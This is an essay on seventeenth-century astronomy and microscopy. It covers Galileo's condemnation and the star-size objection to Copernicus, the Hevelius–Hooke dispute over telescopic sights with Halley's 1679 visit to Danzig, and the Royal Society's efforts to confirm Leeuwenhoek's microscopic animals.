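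Early in 1615 two Dominican friars denounced Galileo to the Roman Inquisition, the Church's court for heresy. In April Cardinal Bellarmine, who had asked the Collegio Romano about the telescope four years before, explained his own position in a letter to Paolo Antonio Foscarini, a friar who had published a defence of Copernicus. He praised Foscarini and Galileo for speaking "suppositionally and not absolutely" (INTERS, *Letter to Paolo A. Foscarini*). He accepted that an astronomer could say the calculations come out better if one supposes that the Earth moves, but he called it "a very dangerous thing" to affirm that it really does (*Cardinal Bellarmine, Attack on the Copernican Theory*). He added that if anyone demonstrated the Earth's motion, theologians would have to reconsider how they read scripture, but he doubted that such a demonstration existed.

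On 19 February 1616 the Inquisition asked its theologians to assess two propositions, that the Sun stands still at the centre of the world and that the Earth moves. Eleven of them answered on 24 February. They judged the first "foolish and absurd in philosophy, and formally heretical", since it contradicts scripture. They judged the second equally foolish and absurd in philosophy, and at least an error in faith. SHiPS's *Galileo Trial*, a set of teaching documents, gives their opinion in Finocchiaro's translation.

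"Philosophy" included what we now call science. *The Inquisition's Semicolon* (2014) reproduces the original document because historians have printed it with different punctuation. Depending on the punctuation, the conflict with scripture is the reason for both judgements on the Sun, or only for the charge of heresy, in which case the theologians were also making a separate scientific judgement. Either way, they gave no scientific reasons. According to the Vatican Observatory, Galileo thought they had relied on Francesco Ingoli, a priest who had sent him an essay against Copernicus.

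On 5 March 1616, the Congregation of the Index, the cardinals in charge of banned books, issued a decree that called the Earth's motion a "false Pythagorean doctrine, altogether contrary to the Holy Scripture". The Inquisition did not publish the charge of heresy that year. The cardinals banned Foscarini's book and all others that taught the same, but only suspended Copernicus's book and a commentary on Job by Diego de Zúñiga "until corrected". They did not mention Galileo. He wrote to Florence the day after the decree that the Church had decided only that the opinion did not agree with scripture. According to INTERS, he was right that the decree did not define a doctrine and that the Church could revoke it.

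In 1620 the Congregation allowed Copernicus's book because much of it was useful, but required changes wherever he discussed the Earth's motion "not as a hypothesis but as an assertion" (Vatican Observatory translation). A Catholic could therefore use Copernicus's methods to calculate where Mars would be next month, as long as he did not claim that the Earth moves. Kepler's textbook of Copernican astronomy, which the Congregation had condemned in 1619, remained banned.

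Galileo also received a personal order. The pope had told Bellarmine to warn him to give up the opinion, and had told the Inquisition's commissary to issue a formal injunction only if he refused. According to the Inquisition's record of 26 February, the commissary immediately ordered Galileo not to "hold, teach, or defend it in any way whatever", without waiting for a refusal. Galileo neither signed the record nor received a copy. In May, to stop a rumour that Galileo had been made to recant, Bellarmine gave him a certificate in which he stated only that nobody could defend or hold the doctrine. Historians still argue about how strict the order was, and Finocchiaro considers the record highly irregular.

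### The trial of 1633

Galileo returned to the subject after Maffeo Barberini became Pope Urban VIII in 1623. His *Dialogue*, printed in Florence in 1632, compares the systems of Ptolemy and Copernicus, officially without deciding between them. A Roman censor had revised the preface, in which Galileo praises the decree of 1616 as a "salutary edict". Readers could still easily tell which side had the better arguments. Galileo left out the Tychonic system and compared Copernicus's system only with Ptolemy's, which the phases of Venus had already refuted.

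Kelly (2026) argues in *Galileo's Three Repudiations of Copernicanism* that Galileo never publicly asserted that Copernicus was right, and that a fair court would have had trouble convicting him. The Inquisition summoned him to Rome without telling him the charges. On 12 April 1633 he testified that his book showed Copernicus's reasoning to be invalid, a claim few of its readers can have believed. The commissary then privately offered him lenient treatment if he pleaded guilty. Galileo admitted that an uninformed reader might find the arguments for Copernicus convincing, and pleaded guilty on 10 May. On 21 June the Inquisition threatened him with torture, and he swore that he had held Ptolemy's opinion since 1616.

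The next day the cardinals declared Galileo "vehemently suspected of heresy". They rejected the excuse that he had left the question undecided, since an opinion "can in no wise be probable" after the Church has declared it contrary to scripture (translation from the website Famous Trials). They banned the *Dialogue* and made him renounce the view that the Earth moves. He spent one night in the Inquisition's prison and the rest of his life under house arrest. Three of the ten judges did not sign the sentence.

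The ban on the *Dialogue* worked poorly outside Italy. A Latin translation appeared in Strasbourg in 1635, and a correspondent in Lyon told Galileo that the prohibition was making money for the booksellers. The ban was more effective in Italy. Kelly lists several people who asked the Inquisition between 1635 and 1641 for permission to read the book, and none is known to have received permission. In 1638 the pope allowed Castelli to visit Galileo more often, but threatened to excommunicate Castelli if they discussed the Earth's motion.

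### The size of the stars

Astronomers had a serious objection to Copernicus that had nothing to do with scripture. If the Earth circles the Sun, the stars should show parallax, a small yearly shift in their positions, much as a nearby tree shifts against distant hills when you walk past it. Nobody had detected any. Copernicus's answer was that the stars are too far away. Tycho objected that they would then have to be enormous, because they do not look like points. He measured the brightest at nearly three arcminutes across, a little less than a tenth of the Moon's width. (An arcminute is a sixtieth of a degree, and an arcsecond is a sixtieth of an arcminute.)

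The calculation is short. Let *a* be the distance from the Earth to the Sun, *D* the distance to a star and *S* the star's diameter. The parallax *p* is the angle that the Earth–Sun distance would fill if we looked from the star, so p = a/D for small angles. The star's disc fills an angle d = S/D in our sky. Dividing the second equation by the first gives

S = (d ÷ p) × a.

If astronomers would have noticed any parallax as large as *p*, and have seen none, the star must be wider than this.

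Early telescopes made the apparent discs of stars smaller but did not remove them. In 1614 Simon Marius, a Protestant astronomer in Ansbach, reported that the brighter stars look round through a good telescope. He concluded that they cannot be as far away as the Copernican system required, and that their appearance fits the Tychonic system. He did not explain his reasoning in detail, but Graney (2009), in *How Marius Was Right and Galileo Was Wrong*, thinks he reasoned carefully from his observations. Galileo had written in 1610 that stars look like blazes of light without a clear edge, but he later measured discs too.

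Riccioli made some of the most careful measurements of the stars' apparent widths. *Riccioli Measures the Stars* (Graney, 2010) describes how he and Grimaldi drew Jupiter in the winter of 1649–50, divided its width into 200 parts, and compared each star with the drawing. They had other Jesuits repeat the comparison. They measured Sirius as 18 arcseconds wide. If they could have detected a parallax of 10 arcseconds but saw none, Sirius in the Copernican system would have to be more than 1.8 times as wide as the Earth–Sun distance, or about 190 times as wide as the Sun. Placing it farther away would make its parallax smaller but require the star to be even larger. In the Tychonic system the stars could lie just beyond Saturn, and Riccioli's measurements then gave them widths between one-seventh and 18 times that of the Earth.

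Galileo tried to answer the objection in the *Dialogue* by assuming that stars are as large as the Sun. The Sun appears about 1,800 arcseconds across, and he estimated that the faintest stars visible to the naked eye appear five-sixths of an arcsecond across. Such a star would be 2,160 times as far away as the Sun. He thought this was far enough to hide its parallax, but the parallax would be 95 arcseconds, which a telescope could reveal. By the same reasoning, a bright star 5 arcseconds across would have a parallax of more than nine arcminutes, which Tycho could have detected with the naked eye.

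Galileo's own notes contained an even clearer problem. In 1617 he recorded Mizar as a double star, with discs of 6 and 4 arcseconds. If both stars were the size of the Sun, one would be 1.5 times as far away as the other, and their parallaxes would differ by almost four arcminutes, many times the gap between the stars. The two would visibly move apart and back together during the year, but they do not.

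Many Copernicans accepted the giant stars. *The Starry Universe of Johannes Kepler* (Graney, 2019) shows that Kepler believed Sirius was wider than the whole planetary system. Kepler pointed out that living things also differ greatly in size, comparing a mite with a 120-foot snake described by Pliny. He found giant stars easier to believe in than a whole sky that whirls round the Earth every day. He and others also took the giant stars as evidence of God's power. Riccioli replied that this answer "cannot satisfy the more prudent men".

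### Riccioli's 126 arguments

Riccioli published his measurements in 1651 in the *Almagestum Novum*, a treatise of more than 1,500 pages. It also contains 126 arguments about the Earth's motion, 49 for it and 77 against, with replies from the other side. Later writers accused him of deciding the question by counting. *126 Arguments Concerning the Motion of the Earth* (Graney, 2011) summarises all the arguments and shows that the accusation is unfair. Riccioli thought that all 49 arguments in favour and most of the 77 against had good answers, and he dismissed some on both sides as silly. He relied on a few that he considered unanswerable, mainly about the sizes of stars and the motion of falling bodies and projectiles. Religious arguments had only a minor role.

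Galileo had argued that no experiment on Earth could reveal its motion, as people below deck on a smoothly sailing ship can't tell whether it is moving. Riccioli saw that the comparison fails if the Earth rotates. The ground would move eastward more slowly the farther north it is, so a cannonball fired north should drift to the east. A ball dropped from a tower should also land slightly to the east, because the top of the tower would move faster than the base. Riccioli had heard that good gunners could fire a shot into the muzzle of an enemy's cannon, and he thought they would have noticed any drift.

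Riccioli's physics was good, and both effects exist, but they are very small. A shot that takes three seconds to fly a kilometre north from Bologna drifts about 15 centimetres. In 1679 Isaac Newton suggested the falling-ball test to Robert Hooke, with a drop of 20 or 30 yards. In England a ball dropped 30 yards lands about two millimetres to the east. Hooke tried the experiment without success, and physicists were still working on it in the early twentieth century.

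It is hard to know how freely Riccioli reached his conclusion. The astronomer Jean Baptiste Delambre thought Riccioli opposed Copernicus only out of duty as a Jesuit, while the historian Edward Grant found him unusually even-handed. Riccioli could not have published the opposite conclusion, so his verdict is weak evidence of what a free astronomer would have decided. But people who did not have to obey Rome also used the star-size argument. Tycho and Marius were Protestants, and Peter Crüger, a mathematician in Danzig, wrote in 1631 that he didn't understand how the Copernican system could survive it.

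### Why the stars looked like discs

The discs were artefacts. When light passes through an opening it spreads out slightly, so even a perfect lens turns a point of light into a small disc with faint rings round it. This is called diffraction. The angle across the disc, measured to the first dark ring, is

θ = 2.44 × λ ÷ A,

where λ is the wavelength of the light, A is the width of the lens, and θ is in radians. Galileo's lens had a working width of roughly 30 millimetres. For green light, with a wavelength of 0.00055 millimetres, θ is about 0.000045 radians, or 9 arcseconds. Sirius is really about 0.006 arcseconds across, so the disc was some 1,500 times too wide.

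The geometry of the star-size argument was sound. Sirius has a parallax of about 0.38 arcseconds. Putting that and its true angular width into Riccioli's formula gives a diameter of 0.016 times the Earth–Sun distance, or about 1.7 times the Sun's diameter.

Diffraction also explains why bright stars looked larger. All stars produce the same pattern in a given telescope, but more of a bright star's pattern is bright enough for the eye to see. George Airy worked this out in 1835. *On the telescopic disks of stars* (Graney and Grayson, 2010) quotes figures from him by which a faint star seen through a 30-millimetre lens should look about 4 arcseconds wide and a bright one nearly 7. Galileo's widths of 4 and 6 arcseconds for the two stars of Mizar were therefore good measurements of the diffraction pattern, not of the stars themselves. Riccioli covered most of his lens to remove the stray rays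 around each star, which made the discs larger because light spreads more through a smaller opening.

Repeating the observations with other small telescopes could not reveal the mistake, because they produced the same discs, so astronomers needed a different kind of test. In 1659 Christiaan Huygens reported that stars shrink when seen through smoked glass, and concluded that they are points. John Flamsteed, later the first Astronomer Royal, objected that the soot on the glass let through only thin rays of light. In 1674 Hooke reported that he had seen a star by day through a 36-foot telescope, and that it was only a very small white point.

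Edmond Halley made a stronger argument in 1720. When the Moon passes in front of a bright star, the star disappears at once. The Moon moves about half an arcsecond each second, so a star four arcseconds wide would take around eight seconds to fade. Riccioli had the equipment to notice the sudden disappearance seventy years earlier.

### Lifting the ban

Direct evidence that the Earth moves came in 1729, when the English astronomer James Bradley announced the aberration of starlight. Rain that falls straight down seems to slant towards someone running through it, and starlight seems to slant in a similar way because the Earth is moving. The Earth travels at about a ten-thousandth of the speed of light, which shifts the apparent positions of the stars by up to 20 arcseconds, in a direction that changes through the year. In 1838 Friedrich Bessel published the first convincing measurement of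 parallax, which was about a third of an arcsecond, far too small for anyone in Galileo's time to detect.

The Church removed the ban in stages. In 1758 it published a new Index of banned books without the general prohibition on Copernican works. But the books by Copernicus, Zúñiga, Foscarini, Kepler and Galileo stayed on the list. Palumbo's *…that the Earth moves and the Sun stands still* notes that many people found this ambiguous.

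The ambiguity caused a dispute in 1819, when Filippo Anfossi, the chief censor in Rome, refused to license an astronomy textbook by Giuseppe Settele, a professor at the city's university. Anfossi relied on the decree of 1616. The Vatican Observatory's *Giuseppe Settele and the final annulment of the decree of 1616* quotes the astronomer Juan Casanovas, who thinks Settele would have had no difficulty if he had written about the Earth's motion as a supposition. Settele refused. The commissary of the Inquisition took his side and advised him to appeal to Pope Pius VII.

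On 16 August 1820 the pope decided that nobody should prevent authors from affirming the Earth's motion as astronomers then understood it. In 1822 the Church extended the permission to other books, and in 1835 it published the first Index without the five Copernican works. *The Inquisition on Galileo's Side?* (2005) treats the episode as a dispute within the Church, in which the Inquisition now defended the Earth's motion against the censor.

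INTERS's *Decree of Approval for the Work "Elements of Astronomy" by Giuseppe Settele* suggests that Settele add notes explaining that later observations had removed earlier difficulties. This was true of the astronomical difficulties, but the theologians of 1616 had based their charge of heresy on scripture, which no observation had changed.

The Church took 210 years to change its doctrine, counting from Galileo's book of 1610 to Pius VII's decision in 1820. The astronomers of the Collegio Romano took nine months to confirm Jupiter's moons.

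### Was the verdict reasonable?

Graney argues that the scientific case against Copernicus was strong even in 1651, and he seems to be right about the first half of the seventeenth century. The Tychonic system explained the phases of Venus, the missing parallax and the apparent sizes of the stars. Its great difficulty was that the whole sky had to turn round the Earth every day, and Riccioli presented it only as the least absurd system available. Galileo wrote in 1641 that the evidence for Copernicus was insufficient and that ordinary instruments could not measure parallax. He was under surveillance at the time, but he was correct on both points. The case against Copernicus became much weaker after Hooke published his observation in 1674 and Newton published his physics in 1687.

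Feyerabend, who had questioned what people could learn from early telescopes, also defended the verdict against Galileo. He argued that the Church had stayed closer than Galileo to reason as people then understood it, and that it was right to consider the social effects of his teaching. Finocchiaro places Feyerabend among the secular critics who blamed Galileo for the harm that science later did. Feyerabend had a point that scientists alone should not decide what a society teaches. But if the Church wanted to keep an unproven theory from being taught as fact, it could have told its own schools to present it as unproven.

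The cardinals did much more than doubt that the Earth moves. Someone who only doubts it can look for parallax and change his mind if he finds it. The sentence of 1633 made it an offence to defend the Earth's motion even as probable, so a Catholic astronomer who found new evidence for it could not openly draw the conclusion. Riccioli's objections would have been just as good without the ban, and his readers could have trusted them more easily, knowing that he was free to disagree with the Church.

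The Church still allowed astronomers to use the Earth's motion as a hypothesis, which limited the damage, especially for people who only wanted to calculate planetary positions. But Bellarmine had asked for a demonstration before he would reconsider scripture, and scientists usually arrive at a demonstration by first judging a theory probable enough to be worth years of work. Hooke and Newton could openly discuss how to prove that the Earth turns, while Castelli could not even talk to Galileo about the Earth's motion.

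A lack of evidence also cannot excuse how long the ban lasted. Bradley's discovery provided evidence in 1729, but the Church took another 91 years to let Settele write that the Earth moves.

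## Hevelius and the dispute over telescopic sights

To find parallax, astronomers had to measure the positions of stars more exactly than Tycho had. In the 1660s and 1670s they disagreed about whether a telescope would help, though nobody in the dispute doubted what telescopes showed. Johannes Hevelius, a brewer and city councillor in Danzig (now Gdańsk), had published an atlas of the Moon in 1647. According to the short history *Observatories*, he built telescopes up to 150 feet long. But he measured star positions with his unaided eye. His chief opponent was Robert Hooke, professor of geometry at Gresham College in London, already well known for his work with microscopes.

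### Open sights and telescopic sights

Hevelius often used a brass sextant with a radius of six feet. It was a sixth of a circle, with a scale of degrees along its curved edge. Two observers each aimed at a different star, and the scale showed the angle between the stars. The sights were open, meaning they had no lenses. Each observer looked through a narrow slit near the eye and lined up the star with a small cylinder at the far end.

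A telescopic sight is a small telescope used to aim a measuring instrument at a star. Hooke's *Animadversions On the first part of the Machina Coelestis* (1674) describes one with two convex lenses. The front lens forms a tiny image of the star inside the tube. The maker stretches two crossed hairs or silk threads exactly where this image forms, and the eyepiece magnifies both. If the threads are slightly out of place, they seem to slide across the star when the observer's eye moves, which makes the fault easy to find. Galileo's telescope had no place for threads, because its concave eyepiece caught the light before it could form an image.

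Hooke thought the eye limited the precision of open sights, however well they were made. He told readers to paint black and white stripes an inch wide on a sheet of paper and walk backwards until the stripes merged. At 287⅓ feet (3,448 inches), each stripe spans 1/3,448 of a radian, or about one arcminute. Hooke wrote that hardly one person in a hundred could distinguish an arcminute, and that nobody could distinguish half of one.

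He was about right, and there are two physical reasons. By the formula for diffraction given earlier, a pupil three millimetres wide spreads a point of light into a disc about 90 arcseconds across. The light receptors at the centre of the retina are also about half an arcminute apart, so a sharper image would not help much. A telescope that magnifies *m* times reduces the smallest angle the observer can distinguish to roughly

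60″ ÷ m,

or 1.5 arcseconds at a power of 40.

Hooke tested whether the eye can separate two stripes, but an astronomer with a sextant has to judge whether a star and an edge line up. People are much better at judging alignment, and can often notice a misalignment of ten arcseconds or less. Hooke treated the two tasks as the same, so he underestimated what a careful observer could do with open sights.

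### What Hevelius feared

The aim of a telescopic sight follows the line from the centre of the front lens to the crossing of the threads. If either moves sideways, the aim changes, but the star still looks centred. In a telescope six feet long, a shift of a hundredth of an inch changes the aim by 0.01 ÷ 72 radians, or 29 arcseconds. Hevelius thought nobody could fix a telescope to an instrument firmly enough to prevent this. Observers would have to retest the sights before every measurement by turning the instrument over, and his largest instruments were too heavy to turn. He also warned that lenses and threads break. His friend Ismael Boulliau, a French astronomer, distrusted the way glass bends light.

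Hooke replied that a plumb line can break too, and that telescopic sights, once adjusted, need less attention than open ones. He had used a pair six feet long to follow a comet in 1665. The geometry partly supports him, since an open sight that shifts by a hundredth of an inch causes the same error as a telescopic sight that shifts by that amount. Hevelius had a good reason to check telescopic sights often, but not to reject them.

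Hevelius accepted lenses for measuring small angles but doubted them for the large ones on which a star catalogue depends. Spiegel (2014), in *John Flamsteed and the turn of the screw*, notes that from 1668 he repeatedly requested a micrometer from London, a device with fine screws that measures small angles inside a telescope.

### From private letters to print

Hooke recommended telescopic sights to Hevelius in 1665. He claimed that an instrument with a radius of one span, about nine inches, could do more with them than a sixty-foot instrument with open sights. Hevelius answered that many things seem certain in theory and fail in practice. He asked for measurements of eight distances between bright stars, from the brightest star in Aries to Aldebaran, then Pollux, Regulus, Spica and so on round the sky back to Aries. This was a good test because the steps in longitude must add up to 360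 degrees, whoever measures them. In December 1668 the Royal Society heard a letter from Hevelius to its secretary, Henry Oldenburg, that challenged Hooke again, but Hooke never supplied the eight distances.

In 1673 Hevelius published the first part of *Machina Coelestis*, a description of his instruments, in which he made fun of an unnamed person who thought telescopic sights were up to forty times more accurate. Hooke replied in lectures, which he printed the next year as the *Animadversions*. He wrote that Hevelius's instruments were no more accurate than Tycho's, and that with telescopic sights his observations might have been forty times more exact. The figure of forty did not come from measurement, and elsewhere in the book Hooke promised a catalogue ten times better and instruments up to sixty times better.

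According to Hooke, Hevelius claimed that his eight distances added up to a full circle to within one arcsecond. Hooke thought each distance was uncertain by at least 30 arcseconds. If all eight were off by that much in the same direction, the total would be off by four arcminutes. Independent errors partly cancel, and would typically add up to about 85 arcseconds (30 × √8), but a total within one arcsecond would still have taken a good deal of luck.

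Hooke's best argument was that telescopic sights left more room for improvement than open sights. The naked eye limits the accuracy of an open-sight instrument, so he thought three feet was large enough for one and that a larger one would be no more accurate. Astronomers could keep improving telescopic instruments by making the telescope longer, the eyepiece stronger and the scale finer. He saw no need for the ten years of trials that Hevelius demanded, because a few looks through a telescope show that it reveals smaller details than the naked eye does.

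Hevelius complained that Hooke "brags only what great things he can do, but doth nothing". This was fair, since Hooke had only a design to set against Hevelius's decades of observations. In December 1674 the Royal Society asked Hooke to perfect his instrument and named a committee, including the architect Christopher Wren, to try it. *Instrumental images* (Vertesi, 2010) describes how the Society's officers meanwhile tried to calm Hevelius. The mathematician John Wallis published a letter congratulating him, and Oldenburg assured him that the Society had not been party to Hooke's attack.

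### Two months in Danzig

Hevelius wanted the Society to send someone who knew telescopic sights. Edmond Halley, who was 22 and had just used such sights to catalogue the southern stars from St Helena, reached Danzig on 26 May 1679 and stayed until 18 July. He brought a quadrant (a quarter-circle instrument) with telescopic sights. BellaOnline's *Johannes Hevelius* identifies the quadrant as one he had used on St Helena.

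*Accounts of Three Books*, a 1685 review in the Society's *Philosophical Transactions*, gives the fullest account, summarising Hevelius's own record. Halley doubted that Hevelius could measure the same distance twice to within an arcminute. On the first evening, in a bright summer sky with the Moon up, Hevelius measured the distance from Regulus to Spica with the large brass sextant and got 54°1′55″. He had got exactly that figure six times between 1658 and 1671. Halley suspected luck, so they repeated the measurement on 1 and 7 June and got the same result.

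For the rest of the visit, Halley chose many of the stars, checked the readings and took turns at the sextant with several other people. He and Hevelius also took the same measurements with different instruments. Hevelius used a small one with open sights, and Halley used his own, much larger one with telescopic sights. Hevelius thought the results showed that open sights were more accurate. He also tried Halley's quadrant but could not work as exactly or as quickly with it.

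On 7 June Halley wrote to Flamsteed, who used telescopic sights at the Royal Observatory in Greenwich. In the letter, quoted by AwesomeStories, Halley says he was surprised "to see so near an agreement" in the sextant distances and could no longer doubt Hevelius's truthfulness. In the testimonial he left in Danzig, he offered himself as a witness to the "almost-incredible certainty" of the instruments. He had seen repeated measurements differ by no more than a small part of an arcminute.

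Later writers disagree about who won. *Observatories* reports that the two methods were equally accurate, to slightly under an arcminute. Verbunt and van Gent (2010), in *The Star Catalogue of Hevelius*, write that Halley found Hevelius's measurements more accurate than those of contemporary telescopic instruments. A tie seems the safer conclusion, because the claim of victory in the review comes from Hevelius. *Johannes Hevelius Polish Seventeenth-Century Brewer and Astronomer* supports this, reporting that Flamsteed's 1676 measurements with telescopic sextants also seemed to agree with those from Danzig.

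Halley's testimonial is mostly about repeatability rather than accuracy. *Astrometric accuracy during the past 2000 years* (Høg 2017) separates a catalogue's internal errors, which show up when an observer repeats a measurement, from its external errors, which show up only against better data. A sextant with a badly divided scale can give the same wrong angle every night. Hevelius also knew what figure to expect for Regulus and Spica, which may have helped him reach it exactly.

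Verbunt and van Gent measured the external errors by comparing Hevelius's finished catalogue, which his wife and collaborator Elisabeth Koopman published in 1690, with positions from the Hipparcos satellite. The typical error is about two arcminutes in each coordinate. Part of it came from his calculations. He used a slightly wrong value for the tilt of the Earth's axis, which shifted latitudes by up to 1.3 arcminutes, and he probably underestimated how much the atmosphere bends starlight. The distances he measured with the sextant may therefore have been more accurate than the catalogue positions he calculated from them.

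Back in England, Halley called Hevelius "an old peevish gentleman" who would not believe that anyone could do better than he had. Vertesi thinks Halley was playing both sides. Halley was certainly more polite in Danzig, but his two statements are compatible, because the instruments could be as good as he had testified even if Hevelius was wrong to think nobody would improve on them.

### The quarrel of 1685

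On 26 September 1679 a fire destroyed Hevelius's observatory, so nobody could repeat the comparison. He rebuilt it with poorer instruments. In April 1685 he sent Francis Aston, by then a secretary of the Royal Society, a letter and his new book, *Annus Climactericus*. The book contained the observations he had made with Halley and 27 letters, most of them about Hooke.

Moxham (2012) says in *Triangulating positions* that the revived controversy threatened to engulf the Society, and that three British learned societies negotiated over it and ended up competing for influence. The review in the *Philosophical Transactions* was conciliatory. It repeats Hevelius's complaints at length but presents them as his, and does not say which sights are better. To show how small five arcseconds is, it compares finding a latitude with that precision to asking whether one is at Charing Cross or Whitehall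 Gate. The Society was still listening to Hevelius in November 1686, when a member read out his letter of 17 April. Hevelius died early in 1687.

The Society's tact did little to delay the new method. According to *Observatories*, the Englishman William Gascoigne invented the micrometer in about 1640, and it came into general use in the 1670s. Most of those thirty or so years had passed before Hevelius and Hooke quarrelled in print. Saridakis (2001), in *Converging Elements in the Development of Late Seventeenth-Century Disciplinary Astronomy*, argues that the quarrel forced astronomers to take sides and so helped to define their profession. If so, the quarrel may even have sped up the change.

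### What happened at Greenwich

The table gives typical errors in star positions, mostly from Høg. The figure for Bradley comes from *Selected astrometric catalogues* (2017).

| Observer | Date of observations | Sights | Typical error |
|---|---|---|---|
| Wilhelm IV's astronomers, Kassel | about 1586 | open | 68″ |
| Tycho Brahe | about 1586 | open | 120″ |
| Hevelius | about 1670 | open | 120″ |
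| Flamsteed, Greenwich | about 1700 | telescopic | 40″ |
| Ole Rømer, Denmark | 1706 | telescopic | 4″ |
| Bradley, Greenwich | from 1743 | telescopic | 1.1″ |

Hooke was right that Hevelius's instruments did not much improve on Tycho's. Hevelius made fewer gross mistakes and catalogued over 50 per cent more stars, but his typical error was the same as Tycho's eighty years earlier. A fortyfold improvement on an error of 120 arcseconds would reduce it to 3 arcseconds. Rømer came close to this in 1706, though the estimate of his accuracy rests on 88 stars and the three nights of observations that survive. Bradley's observations were more accurate than this about seventy years after the *Animadversions*, although later astronomers had to recalculate his positions to get the full benefit.

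Flamsteed improved accuracy only threefold. Older books credit him with errors of 10 to 12 arcseconds, but comparing his positions for 195 stars with modern ones gives errors of about 40 arcseconds. Tycho's errors for his nine best-measured stars were slightly smaller, about 30 arcseconds.

Better sights reduce only one source of error. If an instrument has an aiming error *a* and an independent scale error *d*, the total is typically √(a² + d²). With invented figures of 15 arcseconds for aiming with open sights and 30 for the scale, the total is about 34. Telescopic sights that cut the aiming error to 1 arcsecond reduce the total only to about 30, and few observers would notice. If a better workman then cuts the scale error to 3 arcseconds, the total falls to about 3 with telescopic sights but only to about 15 with open ones. Something like this seems to have happened. Much of Rømer's remaining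 error came from the divisions of his circle, and later gains came from better clocks and metalwork as well as better optics.

This probably explains the tie in 1679. Hevelius had nearly fifty years of practice and had divided some of his scales himself. Halley had a portable instrument and a method that most observatories had used for only a few years. The comparison was a fair test of which instruments and observers were better that summer, but it could not show which method would improve, because nobody in Danzig changed the scale, the clock or the telescope to see what happened.

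Hevelius was 68 and had finished most of his catalogue, so he had good reason to keep his open sights. Greenwich was planning decades of work by people who might not have his eyesight, and the eyepiece of a telescopic sight can be adjusted for a short-sighted observer. Its astronomers had more to learn from Hooke's test with striped paper, which showed the limit of the precision possible with open sights.

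## The microscope from Leeuwenhoek to the 1830s

While Hooke was still in dispute with Hevelius, the Royal Society asked him to check the claims of another foreign correspondent, Antonie van Leeuwenhoek, a cloth merchant and town official in Delft. Leeuwenhoek had reported animals in water that were far too small to see with the naked eye. The Society confirmed his observations in November 1677, about a year after his main letter. But anatomists and doctors did not use microscopes routinely until the middle of the nineteenth century, more than 150 years later.

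### Animals in pepper water

Leeuwenhoek first mentioned "little animals" to the Society in September 1674, after examining cloudy water from a lake. He described many more in a letter of 9 October 1676. *Wrote Letter L-040 of 1676-10-09 to Henry Oldenburg*, a page on the website Lens on Leeuwenhoek, counts 145 observations of 19 series of liquids, about half of them infused with spices. He had put pepper in water to soften it, because he wanted to know why it stings the tongue. About three weeks later he found the water full of living creatures. Oldenburg translated roughly half of the letter and printed the translation in the *Philosophical Transactions* in 1677 as *Observations, Communicated to the Publisher by Mr. Antony van Leewenhoeck*.

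Leeuwenhoek gave sizes by comparison with familiar things. One of the creatures in rainwater was to a cheese mite as a bee is to a horse. A hundred of the smallest sort in pepper water, laid in a row, would be shorter than a grain of coarse sand, so a million (100³) would take up less space than the grain. He later explained that 80 such grains make an inch. The length of one creature is therefore less than

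25.4 mm ÷ 80 ÷ 100 ≈ 0.003 mm,

or about 3 micrometres. Lane (2015), in *The unseen world*, concludes that these were bacteria. He adds that in 1981 Brian Ford photographed specimens through one of Leeuwenhoek's surviving microscopes and made out details smaller than a micrometre.

Many people doubted Leeuwenhoek. After his letter of 1674, Oldenburg published only three of his next twelve letters, none of which mentioned the animals. Christiaan Huygens wrote from Paris in January 1675 that he had tried and failed to see some of what Leeuwenhoek saw, and suspected that these were "illusions of his sight". History Today's *The Invention of Microbiology* quotes the philosopher John Locke saying that people had laughed at such stories from Holland.

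Leeuwenhoek knew about the doubts, and in November 1676 he told Huygens's father that he had written up his observations as a journal so that people in England and elsewhere would believe them (letter printed in his *Alle de brieven. Deel 2*, 1941). The journal contains good evidence that the animals were not artefacts. He often looked at the same water every day for a week and saw nothing, then found thousands of creatures in a drop, whereas a flaw in the lens would have been visible from the first day.

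### What Leeuwenhoek kept secret

The Society heard the first part of the letter on 1 February 1677 and asked Leeuwenhoek for his method of observing so that it could confirm the results. It asked again two weeks later. Lens on Leeuwenhoek's *Secrets* quotes what he wrote in the letter about his way of seeing the smallest animals, "That I keep for myself alone." In March he described part of the method. He filled a thin glass tube with water, divided it into 25 or more parts, and held it in front of the microscope with metal springs. But he said he could see much smaller animals only with other lenses and methods, which he would not reveal. In 1685 he told Thomas Molyneux, who visited him for the Society, that he owned better microscopes that nobody else had looked through.

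Špeldová (2015), in *Pochybná svědectví pana Leeuwenhoeka*, attributes this secrecy to the custom of craftsmen, who guarded the methods they depended on for their living. Galileo had similar reasons for not sharing his telescopes. The explanation fits Leeuwenhoek less well, because he had other income and, according to Robertson (2023), in *Antoni van Leeuwenhoek 1723–2023*, made microscopes only for his own use. He later had good reason to fear plagiarism, but by then he had already refused to share his method. Nicolaas Hartsoeker, a young visitor, saw sperm through Leeuwenhoek's microscope and then claimed the discovery in Paris.

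Leeuwenhoek sent the Royal Society signed statements from witnesses. The edition of his letters lists five declarations signed by eight men, including three clergymen, a doctor, a notary and a lawyer, though historians often mention eight testimonies. According to Lens on Leeuwenhoek's *1677*, two Lutheran pastors saw at least 200 animals in one-fiftieth of the water. The doctor, the notary and the lawyer reported more than 500 in each of 90 parts, or at least 45,000 in total.

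These declarations made it unlikely that Leeuwenhoek had made up the animals, but they could not rule out a fault in his instruments, since all the witnesses had used microscopes he had built. None of the witnesses was a natural philosopher, although Lane notes that a gentleman's word carried great weight at the time. The Society wanted an independent replication.

### Hooke's three attempts

In the spring of 1677 the Society asked Nehemiah Grew, a botanist experienced with microscopes, to look for the animals, but he did not find them. Oldenburg died in September, and on 15 October the Society asked Hooke to make a microscope as powerful as Leeuwenhoek's. Hooke had published a famous book of microscope drawings, *Micrographia*, in 1665, but had hardly used the instrument for years because of his weak eyesight.

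*Hooke's Three Tries*, from Lens on Leeuwenhoek, reproduces the minutes of the meetings at which Hooke showed his results. English dates were ten days behind Dutch ones.

| Date in London (in Delft) | Liquid | Equipment | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 November (11 November) | pump water | microscope and thin glass tubes | no animals |
| 8 November (18 November) | rainwater with whole black pepper, steeped for two or three days | better microscope, thinner tubes, light from any side | no animals |
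| 15 November (25 November) | rainwater with whole black pepper, steeped for nine or ten days | a glass magnifying "about an hundred thousand times in bulk" | great numbers of animals |

Hooke used the tubes because he thought a narrow tube full of water acts as an extra lens. The tubes could not have helped on 1 November if the pump water had no animals in it. Leeuwenhoek's letter gave a reason to expect this, because he had found animals in his own well in late summer but none in winter.

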